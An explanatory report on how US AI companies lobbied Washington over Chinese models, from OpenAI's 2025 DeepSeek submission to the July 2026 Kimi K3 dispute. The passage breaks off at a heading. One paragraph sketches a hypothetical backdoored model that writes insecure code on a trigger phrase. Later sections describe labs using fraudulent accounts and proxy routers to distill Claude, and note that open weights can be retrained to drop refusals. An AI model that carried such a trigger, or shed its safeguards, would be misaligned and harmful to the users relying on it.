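# What OpenAI, Anthropic and other US AI companies asked Washington to do about Chinese AI models

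## DeepSeek and OpenAI's submission of March 2025

Since early 2025, the leading US AI companies have asked their government to act against Chinese competitors. Their requests range from tighter controls on chips to limits on the use of Chinese models. OpenAI made one of the first and most widely reported requests in March 2025, in a policy paper for the White House that singled out the Chinese company DeepSeek. By July 2026, the matter had become an open dispute over whether Americans should remain free to use Chinese models that anyone can download.

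DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* put R1 on par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

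People can use R1 in two ways, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. DeepSeek runs a hosted service, with an app and a programming interface that send users' text to its servers in China. R1 is also an open-weight model, which means DeepSeek published its trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. OpenAI's leading models were closed, meaning it kept the weights and sold access. A firm that downloads a Chinese model doesn't have to send anything to China. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Two House committees that looked into the practice accepted that it substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

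R1 also brought the term "distillation" into politics. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models.

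Trump had meanwhile revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and called for an "AI Action Plan", which came out in July 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) began collecting advice for the plan in February (The Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI submitted a 15-page response, dated March 13, 2025 and cleared for publication, under the name of Christopher Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and other companies also responded.

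OpenAI built its request on the AI diffusion rule, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced American chips. Close allies were in the top tier and faced few limits. Most other countries were in the middle tier, with caps on how much computing power they could import. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could import almost none of the chips.

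### The case against DeepSeek

OpenAI makes its argument about DeepSeek in a few paragraphs near the start of the submission. Lehane begins by playing down R1, writing that its abilities were "at best on par with several US models" and that its release mattered mainly because it showed how close China had come to the US.

Then he compares DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. He warns against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk settings, because the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel the company to manipulate its models and cause harm. The comparison was potent in Washington. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee called Huawei's equipment a threat to American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The House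 Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP retold that history in their November 2026 joint report on Chinese AI.

The analogy fits only in part. A maker of network equipment can keep sending software updates to equipment already in use, but DeepSeek has no control over a copy of R1 that somebody has already downloaded. Anything harmful in that copy would have to be in the weights from the start. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its input, and anyone who adapted the model might inherit the flaw without knowing it. This is a reasonable worry for a power grid, but OpenAI gave no sign of having found such a flaw in R1, and Lehane wrote only of a "potential".

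Lehane's next charge concerns privacy. He writes that because DeepSeek is "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", its users give up their privacy and security. Chinese law, he says, obliges the company to hand over user data on demand, and the company uses the data "to train more capable systems for the CCP's use". The legal claim is sound. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and DeepSeek's own privacy policy disclosed that it kept user data in China. Many chatbot companies train on their users' conversations, but the paper cites no source for its claim that DeepSeek did so on the Party's behalf. The whole charge also concerns only the hosted service. It does not apply to a hospital or a bank that runs the downloaded weights on a machine with no connection to DeepSeek.

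The last claim is that DeepSeek's models are more likely than others to give instructions for identity fraud, intellectual property theft and other illicit acts. This claim does seem to have evidence behind it. The only outside source linked on that page of the paper is a security evaluation of DeepSeek by Cisco, the American network-equipment company. Lehane blames the weakness on the CCP, which he says regards violations of American IP rights as "a feature, not a flaw". It is equally plausible that DeepSeek, a small company in a hurry, had done little safety training.

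Lehane never mentions distillation by name in the 15-page paper, though OpenAI had been complaining about it since January. He refers several times to "IP theft", and where he gives examples, they are stolen model weights and chip designs.

### "State-subsidized" and "state-controlled"

OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled without separating the two claims. A government can subsidize a company without controlling it, or the reverse, and the evidence for each claim is different.

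In March 2025, there was little public evidence that the Chinese state subsidized DeepSeek. According to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, High-Flyer had funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet, and DeepSeek took no outside venture capital until 2026. DeepSeek did work in a Hangzhou technology corridor that the state subsidizes, but counting that as a subsidy to DeepSeek would make every firm in the corridor state-subsidized. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, found in *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that developers of models and applications enjoyed a favorable environment but received less direct state support than the layers of the AI stack beneath them.

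State money arrived later. In May 2026, while DeepSeek was still negotiating its first outside funding, Fortune (2026) named the government's semiconductor fund as lead investor and wrote that the check "came from the Chinese government". The round closed in June at roughly 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. In October DeepSeek raised a second, larger round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave details of the investors in both rounds, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 relayed the breakdown in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State investors turned out to have supplied only 2% of the first round, which matches the 1 billion yuan that China's national AI fund put in. In the second, state investors including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life supplied about 27% of 105.5 billion yuan, or some 28 billion. Across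 both rounds the state's share was about 19%.

State-backed investors have funded other labs besides DeepSeek. Cheng (2026), in the state-run *China Daily*, described them "piling into" the country's leading AI startups, including Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

Whether any of this is a subsidy depends on the terms. A state insurer that buys shares at the price Tencent pays is making an investment. A subsidy would be something provided below the market price, such as free computing power. In the foreword to their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the two House committees alleged that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. That passage describes the developers as a group, as does the phrase "sustained state support" in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic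 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. OpenAI's claim of state subsidy therefore fits the Chinese industry of late 2026 better than it fitted DeepSeek when Lehane made it in March 2025, and money that arrived in 2026 is not evidence that he was right then.

Liang has corporate control of DeepSeek. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the June round strengthened his hold. According to 智东西, outside investors in that round had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The only exception was the national AI fund, a state investor with 2% of the round. It received a privilege that Tencent, which invested ten times as much, did not, but that privilege falls far short of control. The Carnegie Endowment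 (2025), a Washington think tank, described China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success after R1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state directed the project.

Share ownership is in any case a poor guide to who controls a company. In June 2026, while the Chinese fund was finalizing its talks with DeepSeek, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing a stake in OpenAI and other American labs, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026).

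The better argument for calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" is legal. Chinese authorities can demand a company's data, and Chinese rules require generative AI services offered to the public to respect "core socialist values". As a result, DeepSeek's chatbot would not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* noted this refusal but found no direct evidence of government control. If control means the power to compel, the label is accurate, but it applies equally to Alibaba, Tencent and every other company in China, so it doesn't distinguish DeepSeek from them.

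### The ban clause

The request that made the headlines comes five pages after the accusation, in the chapter on export controls, which does not mention DeepSeek. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers but redraw them, and to remove the caps on computing power. Tier I would expand to include any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a fairly low risk of letting chips leak. Tier II would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled chips reach China. Tier III, meaning China and a few countries aligned with it, would have no access to "democratic AI systems".

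For Tier I and Tier II countries, Lehane lists measures to win market share and measures to protect American technology. For Tier III, he proposes only strict export controls, which the government could also expand. He writes that security requirements to protect the American intellectual property that data centers in Tier I countries need "could include" four things. One is "Banning the use of PRC-produced equipment ...". The only risk he names is IP theft. The other three would bar dealings with the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries, keep corporate control in Tier I hands and impose cybersecurity standards.

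It is unclear which models the proposal would have banned. The phrase about violating privacy and creating security risks could limit the ban to Chinese models that do both, in which case somebody would have to decide which ones do. Lehane proposes no test and no authority for that decision. The phrase could also simply describe Chinese models as OpenAI saw them, in which case the ban would cover them all. English grammar favors the narrower reading, since no comma sets the phrase off. The accusations earlier in the paper suggest that OpenAI thought the ban would cover DeepSeek, at least, under either reading. OpenAI made no specific claim about Alibaba's Qwen or the other Chinese models.

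The clause's reasoning is even harder to apply to downloaded weights. It cites user privacy, which is a problem with DeepSeek's hosted service. But that service runs in China, and the clause sets requirements for data centers in Tier I countries. A data center in Frankfurt or Osaka would run a downloaded copy, which sends no user data to DeepSeek. The security risks could still justify the clause, for instance if a tampered model might steal from the American systems on neighboring machines, but Lehane does not spell out any such mechanism.

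It is unclear whether the clause applies inside the United States. The diffusion rule governed exports, and the paper's summary says the chapter deals with countries "seeking access to American AI". The chapter's description of Tier I begins with "American allies". In that context, the clause seems to require foreign data centers that want American chips to keep out Chinese chips and models. It could be stretched to cover American data centers if the United States counts as a Tier I country, and the paper doesn't rule this out. Nothing in the paper would stop an American from running R1 on a laptop.

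OpenAI also made milder proposals about Chinese models in the same paper. In the chapter on regulation, it proposed that the federal government evaluate foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", which would mean testing them rather than banning them. In the export chapter, it was open about a commercial aim, advising that any controls on model weights should favor the spread of American models over Chinese ones.

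### How the press read it

The first day's coverage left out most of this. TechRadar described OpenAI's request to the government in three different ways in one article: a ban on DeepSeek in the headline, a ban "in critical areas" in the summary, and a ban in "governments, military, and intelligence services" in the opening sentence. Nothing in the 15-page submission matches the last version. The closest text is the item just above the ban clause, about ties to the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries, and TechRadar may have confused the two. The article did then quote the ban clause itself, including its qualifier.

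The trade site Techstrong, in *OpenAI Labeling DeepSeek State-Subsidized Calls for Ban*, reported that OpenAI had urged Washington to consider banning DeepSeek's models "and others produced in the People's Republic of China". This matches the broad reading in scope and omits both the data centers and the qualifier. The Washington Times led with regulation, export controls and copyright, which take up most of the submission.

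Among the critics, the Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) described the proposal most accurately, because it placed the ban in the Tier I countries, though it too left out the qualifier. It read OpenAI's submission as a plea to outlaw a competitor, the third instance of a "tiresome trope" after Huawei and TikTok, and as protectionism in "democratic garb". The charge of self-interest was made again, much more forcefully, in July 2026. Futurism's *Controlled Opposition* instead criticized OpenAI's labels for DeepSeek, and saw no indication that the CCP owned or controlled the company. It wrongly described DeepSeek as backed by venture capitalists, when the company had no such backers at the time.

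### Purchasing, state laws and copyright

The reports of a government ban may have come partly from OpenAI's last chapter, which is about federal purchasing. In it, OpenAI names no Chinese model and does not ask for a ban. It complains that the government takes 12 to 18 months to approve a cloud service under its security program, FedRAMP, compared with one to three months in the private sector. Lehane proposes a faster path for AI tools and suggests criteria for it, including incorporation in the United States, clearance on foreign ownership, control or influence, and a "first-party" model in the top 20 of a recognized benchmark.

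DeepSeek could not meet these conditions, but neither could many American firms. A Texas startup that sold agencies a tool built on downloaded Qwen weights would not meet the "first-party" condition because it had not made the model, and the same would be true if it had built on another company's American model. A small American lab with its own model would fail if that model ranked thirtieth. Only the few companies with leading models of their own, including OpenAI, were sure to qualify. The conditions were for faster approval, however, so a vendor that missed them would have faced the ordinary wait.

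Elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI relies more heavily on China to argue for domestic policies it wanted. One was relief from state legislation. Lehane counts 781 AI bills in the states that year and argues that such laws bind American companies while Chinese ones largely escape them, so China gains from every new rule. He proposes a voluntary partnership with the federal government whose members would be exempt from state rules on the security of advanced models. Fortune (2025) saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in the further proposal to give companies that joined easier access to government contracts.

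The other domestic request concerned copyright. Authors and publishers were suing AI companies, including OpenAI, for using their work as training data, and the companies replied that American law allowed this as fair use. The submission cites DeepSeek again here, as proof that the American lead is not safe. Lehane argues that Chinese developers will use copyrighted data whatever the law is, and that if American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument requires only a strong Chinese competitor, which R1 was, and does not depend on DeepSeek being subsidized, controlled or dangerous to its users. Judging by the space OpenAI gave them, these domestic requests mattered more to it than the ban, which is one item in one list.

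### The end of the diffusion rule

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the diffusion rule, before most of the requirements had taken effect. This ended the country-by-country caps on computing power, as OpenAI had asked, but it also removed the framework into which OpenAI had written its proposed ban. Without the rule there were no Tier I data centers and no security requirements for them, so the proposed ban lapsed before anyone had to settle what it meant. Anyone who wanted to restrict Chinese models after that needed another legal instrument, such as purchasing rules, the Commerce Department's powers over trade with foreign companies, or a new act of Congress.

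## Other requests, March 2025 to mid-July 2026: chip controls, safety testing and curbs on copying

OpenAI's paper was one of 10,068 responses to the White House's call for advice, according to NITRD, the federal research office that published them. Anthropic, which filed a week before OpenAI, was at least as worried about China, but it wanted the government to restrict chips and test models, and it had a different complaint about DeepSeek.

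### Anthropic's submission

Anthropic sent OSTP a ten-page document on March 6, 2025 (Anthropic 2025). The company thought that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and it wanted to slow China's efforts to build them. Its most concrete security requests concerned chips.

The H20 was at the top of the list. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to get around the existing export limits, and Anthropic called its exemption a loophole and asked the administration to close it. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the initial training of a model, but it has a lot of memory and is very good at generating text. That makes it useful to developers of reasoning models, who rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of attempted answers and learns from the ones that score well.

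Most of the other chip requests dealt with smuggling. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in a Tier II country could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and such orders did not count against the rule's caps. Anthropic wanted to lower this threshold and require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. A week later, OpenAI, by contrast, asked the government to remove the caps on computing power altogether. Both companies cited China in support of their requests.

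Anthropic also asked for help protecting American labs from spies. Anyone who steals a finished model's weights gets the product of the computing power that export controls deny to China, so a single theft could undo much of what the controls achieve. The company proposed channels to share intelligence about threats, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new federal security standards for the computers that train and run AI.

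Anthropic mentioned DeepSeek only in its request about testing. It wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system, "foreign or domestic", for uses that threaten national security, and it said DeepSeek's R1 model made this urgent. In Anthropic's early tests, R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording showed clear malicious intent. In the same passage, Anthropic conceded that DeepSeek did not yet show capabilities with direct national security implications.

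Anthropic's argument works better against an open-weight model than OpenAI's earlier complaints about state control and user data, because a model that answers questions about pathogens will do so wherever it is run. But an American open-weight model with weak safeguards would pose the same problem, and anyone who has any model's weights can train it to stop refusing. Anthropic's request allows for this, since the testing would cover American models as well as Chinese ones.

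In the ten pages, Anthropic never asks the government to bar Chinese models, from data centers or from anything else. It asks for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", which would stop American weights from leaving the country but not Chinese weights from coming in. It also says the law should require "developers like Anthropic" to test AI systems for critical security risks if evidence shows that the systems pose them.

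### Clark's answers to Congress

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the House Select Committee on the CCP in June 2025 and answered members' written questions that September. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) gave figures for the claim about biological weapons. Anthropic had given R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, 24 expert-level questions that specialists rated as "concerning". The model refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

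The difference is large, but Representative Haley Stevens had written in her question that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, and by Anthropic's own count two of its newest models refused about half. The test was also small, and a count of refusals doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anybody build a weapon. Clark wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks, but he warned that an uninhibited model like R1-0528 could help people toward harmful goals that a properly safeguarded model would refuse to assist.

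Stevens asked what Congress should do to require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign systems before they spread on American platforms. Clark first suggested keeping chips from DeepSeek. He also suggested strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, so that it could evaluate all advanced systems before widespread deployment, with particular attention to developers in authoritarian countries. Elsewhere he asked Congress to make CAISI permanent in law. CAISI can test a model before deployment only if the developer provides it in advance. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has no reason to do that, so CAISI would usually have to wait for the public release.

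Stevens also raised an idea closer to a ban, asking whether Congress should consider "guardrails or licensing structures" for open-source models where national security was at risk. Clark replied that the government should be able to test models of every kind, "foreign or domestic, open or proprietary", but did not address licensing.

Clark was much more insistent about chips. By then the administration had decided to license the H20 for sale to China, and he wrote that Anthropic was "very concerned". He noted that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed $16 billion in H20 orders in the first quarter of 2025 alone. He argued that the controls worked, citing reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and Liang's admission that DeepSeek was short of computing power. R1 complicates that argument, because Anthropic estimated that it temporarily cut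 the American lead from 18 months to 6. Clark answered that DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia H800s, which it had probably bought before the October 2023 controls covered them.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google published a 12-page submission on the same day as OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House*, 2025). It objected to the diffusion rule, saying it imposed "disproportionate" burdens (Fortune, 2025). Google also asked for "balanced" export controls, partnerships with the national laboratories and federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Axios (2025), whose summary lists no measure against Chinese models. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasted Google's emphasis on economic growth with OpenAI's picture of a contest with China.

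Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the other companies that filed, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. A few months earlier, in November 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company would make its open Llama models available to US agencies and contractors working on national security. He argued that open models would help establish American leadership. If the worry is that the world will build on Chinese open models, offering developers a good American one would address it without restricting anyone.

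OpenAI endorsed the same remedy within two months of its submission. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on May 8, records Senator Ted Budd asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about Chinese open models. Budd feared that developers, particularly in poorer countries, would be drawn to build their applications on them. Altman replied that the United States should lead in both open and closed models and that OpenAI would release an open one that summer, which it did in August. When Budd asked how federal policy could help, Altman talked about energy and did not mention the ban his company had proposed in March.

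At the same hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen, who had introduced bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices and away from federal contractors, asked what the approach to models from adversarial countries should be. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered that DeepSeek had produced both an app and an open model. He said Microsoft did not let its employees use the app and kept it out of its app store, because of data going back to China and content that resembled Chinese propaganda. He said the model was different because Microsoft could go into it, analyze it and change it "to remove the harmful side effects".

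Microsoft barred its staff from using the DeepSeek app but was already selling access to R1 on its Azure cloud, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use*. The two policies are consistent because the app and the model pose different risks. The main concern with the app is where the data goes, which testing in America can't change. With R1 on Azure, the remaining risks are in the model itself, including propaganda and insecure code, both of which Dataconomy named. Those risks call for inspecting and retraining the model, and possibly keeping it out of the most sensitive systems. A law that simply prohibited "DeepSeek" would treat the app and the model alike.

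Smith gave no technical details about Microsoft's changes, so nobody outside the company could judge how well the cleaning had worked. The distinction he drew is still valid, although Microsoft had a financial interest in it, since a cloud provider earns money from whatever model its customers run.

### The complaints about copying

In 2026 distillation became the companies' main grievance. On February 12, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the CCP a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Reuters and Bloomberg reported on copies they had seen, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says OpenAI released the memo publicly.

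OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo quoted OpenAI's claim that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using "obfuscated third-party routers". These routers resell access to many companies' models through one connection, so OpenAI can't see who wrote a request. According to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out.

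The memo also described a change in technique. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) cited OpenAI as reporting that distillers no longer just collected its models' answers but also used the models to filter training data and to rate a new model's responses in place of people.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The paper said the labs used proxy services that resell access. It said one service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with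 those of unrelated customers.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after | How Anthropic says it identified the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer vision | metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
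| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the letter said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. That was well above the other three labs' combined total.

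Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The three labs in the February report had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered it. Anthropic described its indicators but did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Some of the evidence is specific enough to be persuasive. For example, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

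### What the counts can show

If the attributions are right, Chinese labs got access to Claude on a large scale, against Anthropic's terms, and made some effort to hide it. This is hard to stop because the use of each account can look ordinary. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba average about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily produce. Anthropic said it recognizes distillation by the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

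Exchange counts are a poor measure of how much a Chinese model owes to Claude. An exchange may be a one-line answer or a long program, and the lab may train on it, throw it away, or use it only to grade its own model's work. DeepSeek, the company Washington talks about most, accounts for less than one percent of the exchanges in the February report, yet some of its requests were especially useful. It asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is the kind of data a developer needs to train a reasoning model.

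Even a small number of exchanges can help improve a model. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 describes training smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which made them much better at reasoning. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges is a modest but useful set and 13 million is a great deal. But those were small models learning from a much stronger one, and a lab whose own model is already close to Claude may gain less from each example. Measuring the gain would require training the same model without the copied data and comparing the two, which only the labs could do.

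Anthropic nonetheless wrote that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it didn't estimate how much. Mahmood, who was urging Congress to act, admitted that the effect is "hard to estimate". He pointed out that Chinese models had stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023, and argued that such a regular lag would naturally result from copying but hardly from independent invention. A lasting shortage of chips, or a habit of reading American papers and reproducing the methods, would also produce a regular lag, so the lag doesn't show how much of the labs' progress is due to distillation. He also cited R1's base model often calling itself ChatGPT. That is weak evidence as well, because by 2024 the web was full of text that ChatGPT had written, and any developer who scraped it would have picked some up.

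Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method, which labs apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic distinguishes the illicit kind by the use of false accounts, the breach of its terms and the benefit to a competitor. The first two are fairly clear wrongs against a supplier, but treating them as a matter of national security requires a further argument.

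### What the companies wanted done about it

That further argument concerned safeguards and chips. Anthropic wrote that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons, and that the danger multiplies if the developer then publishes the weights. This was its most direct complaint about Chinese open models up to that point. It asked for a coordinated response from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers, but did not ask the government to stop Americans from using the models. It also said it was already sharing technical indicators with other labs and the authorities. OpenAI similarly wanted the government to work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses", according to the passage Mahmood quoted from its memo.

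Anthropic also used the affair to defend export controls. It argued that China's rapid progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because part of that progress comes from copying, and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because the expensive work of producing the answers happens on Anthropic's computers, and distillation costs the copier much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The copier still needs chips to train on the results, and needs a lot of them for reinforcement learning, so controls would limit distillation but not come close to preventing it.

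Existing export controls also did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in an article on the Alibaba accusation. If the letter was right, Alibaba had closed part of the gap with fake accounts and innocuous-looking questions, without stealing servers or smuggling chips. Anthropic wanted the government's help with this, and by June it had a large commercial stake in getting it, because cheap copies of Claude's abilities would make its business harder to defend.

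That same month, OpenAI called for mandatory security evaluations run by the government, after offering a voluntary partnership in March 2025. The government could easily enforce such a requirement on American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But a Chinese lab can publish its weights without Washington's permission, so a requirement to test its models would have to bind the American companies that host them or build on them. Anthropic kept asking for tighter chip controls, as it had since its first submission in March 2025, and repeated the request at Aspen in July 2026.

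## The dispute of July 2026 over banning Chinese open-weight models

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot, one of the Chinese labs that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude, released the model Kimi K3. Moonshot said it had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In blind tests run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. It was also roughly 40% cheaper, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

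Moonshot said that K3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind the best closed models. K3 was available only as a hosted service for its first eleven days. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, so most of the dispute over open weights took place before anyone could download the model.

### Ball, Sacks and the talk of a ban

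On July 17, Dean Ball posted about K3 on X. Ball had worked on the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser and had joined OpenAI earlier that month as head of strategic futures. In a passage quoted at length in Glenn's *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, he guessed that the Trump administration would come to see its "best strategy" as creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. He thought it wouldn't need a ban, because agencies could issue warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, until banks and other regulated companies backed away from the models. The warnings, he wrote, "needn't be that well justified". He added that the government probably shouldn't scare the big cloud companies out of hosting the models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

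David Sacks had given up his official title as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Over the weekend Ball denied recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" (Axios, *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026). Sacks called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" "completely unacceptable" (Weber and Renbarger, *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, 2026).

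The post begins with "I would guess", which supports Ball's account of it as a prediction. But The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quoted another line in which Ball wrote of "a happy middle ground", which readers could fairly take as a recommendation about how far to go. Either way, it was one employee's post, not a request from OpenAI to the government.

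The prediction looked well informed on July 20, when Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese open models. Officials had considered and dropped several such plans in 2025. One unnamed source described an approach "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies that used the models. On July 19, Sacks had written that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

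### The letters and the accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, nearly 200 startups and investors wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and OSTP director Michael Kratsios as the newly formed Little Tech Association. The group included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). One founder predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die" (Semafor, 2026, *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI*). The real number would depend on how many could switch to another model and afford it.

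The same day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, and that the platform let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* noted that he did not explain how the government knew this. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

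The dates limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and switched it off worldwide on June 12, after the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals. The outage lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Fable 5 was therefore publicly available for about two and a half weeks before K3 came out, which was enough time to collect data for the last stages of training but hardly enough to shape the whole model. thezvi likewise thought distillation from Claude had clearly contributed to K3 but accounted for nowhere near all of it. Ball also wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

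Twenty-five companies and organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), on July 24. Microsoft coordinated it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Arena, whose tests had ranked K3 first. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

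OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the letter's first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By August 2, Willison counted 235 companies. Signing committed OpenAI to little because, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune, the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, so a company could sign it and still support sanctions on a particular Chinese lab for copying.

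### Amodei's statement

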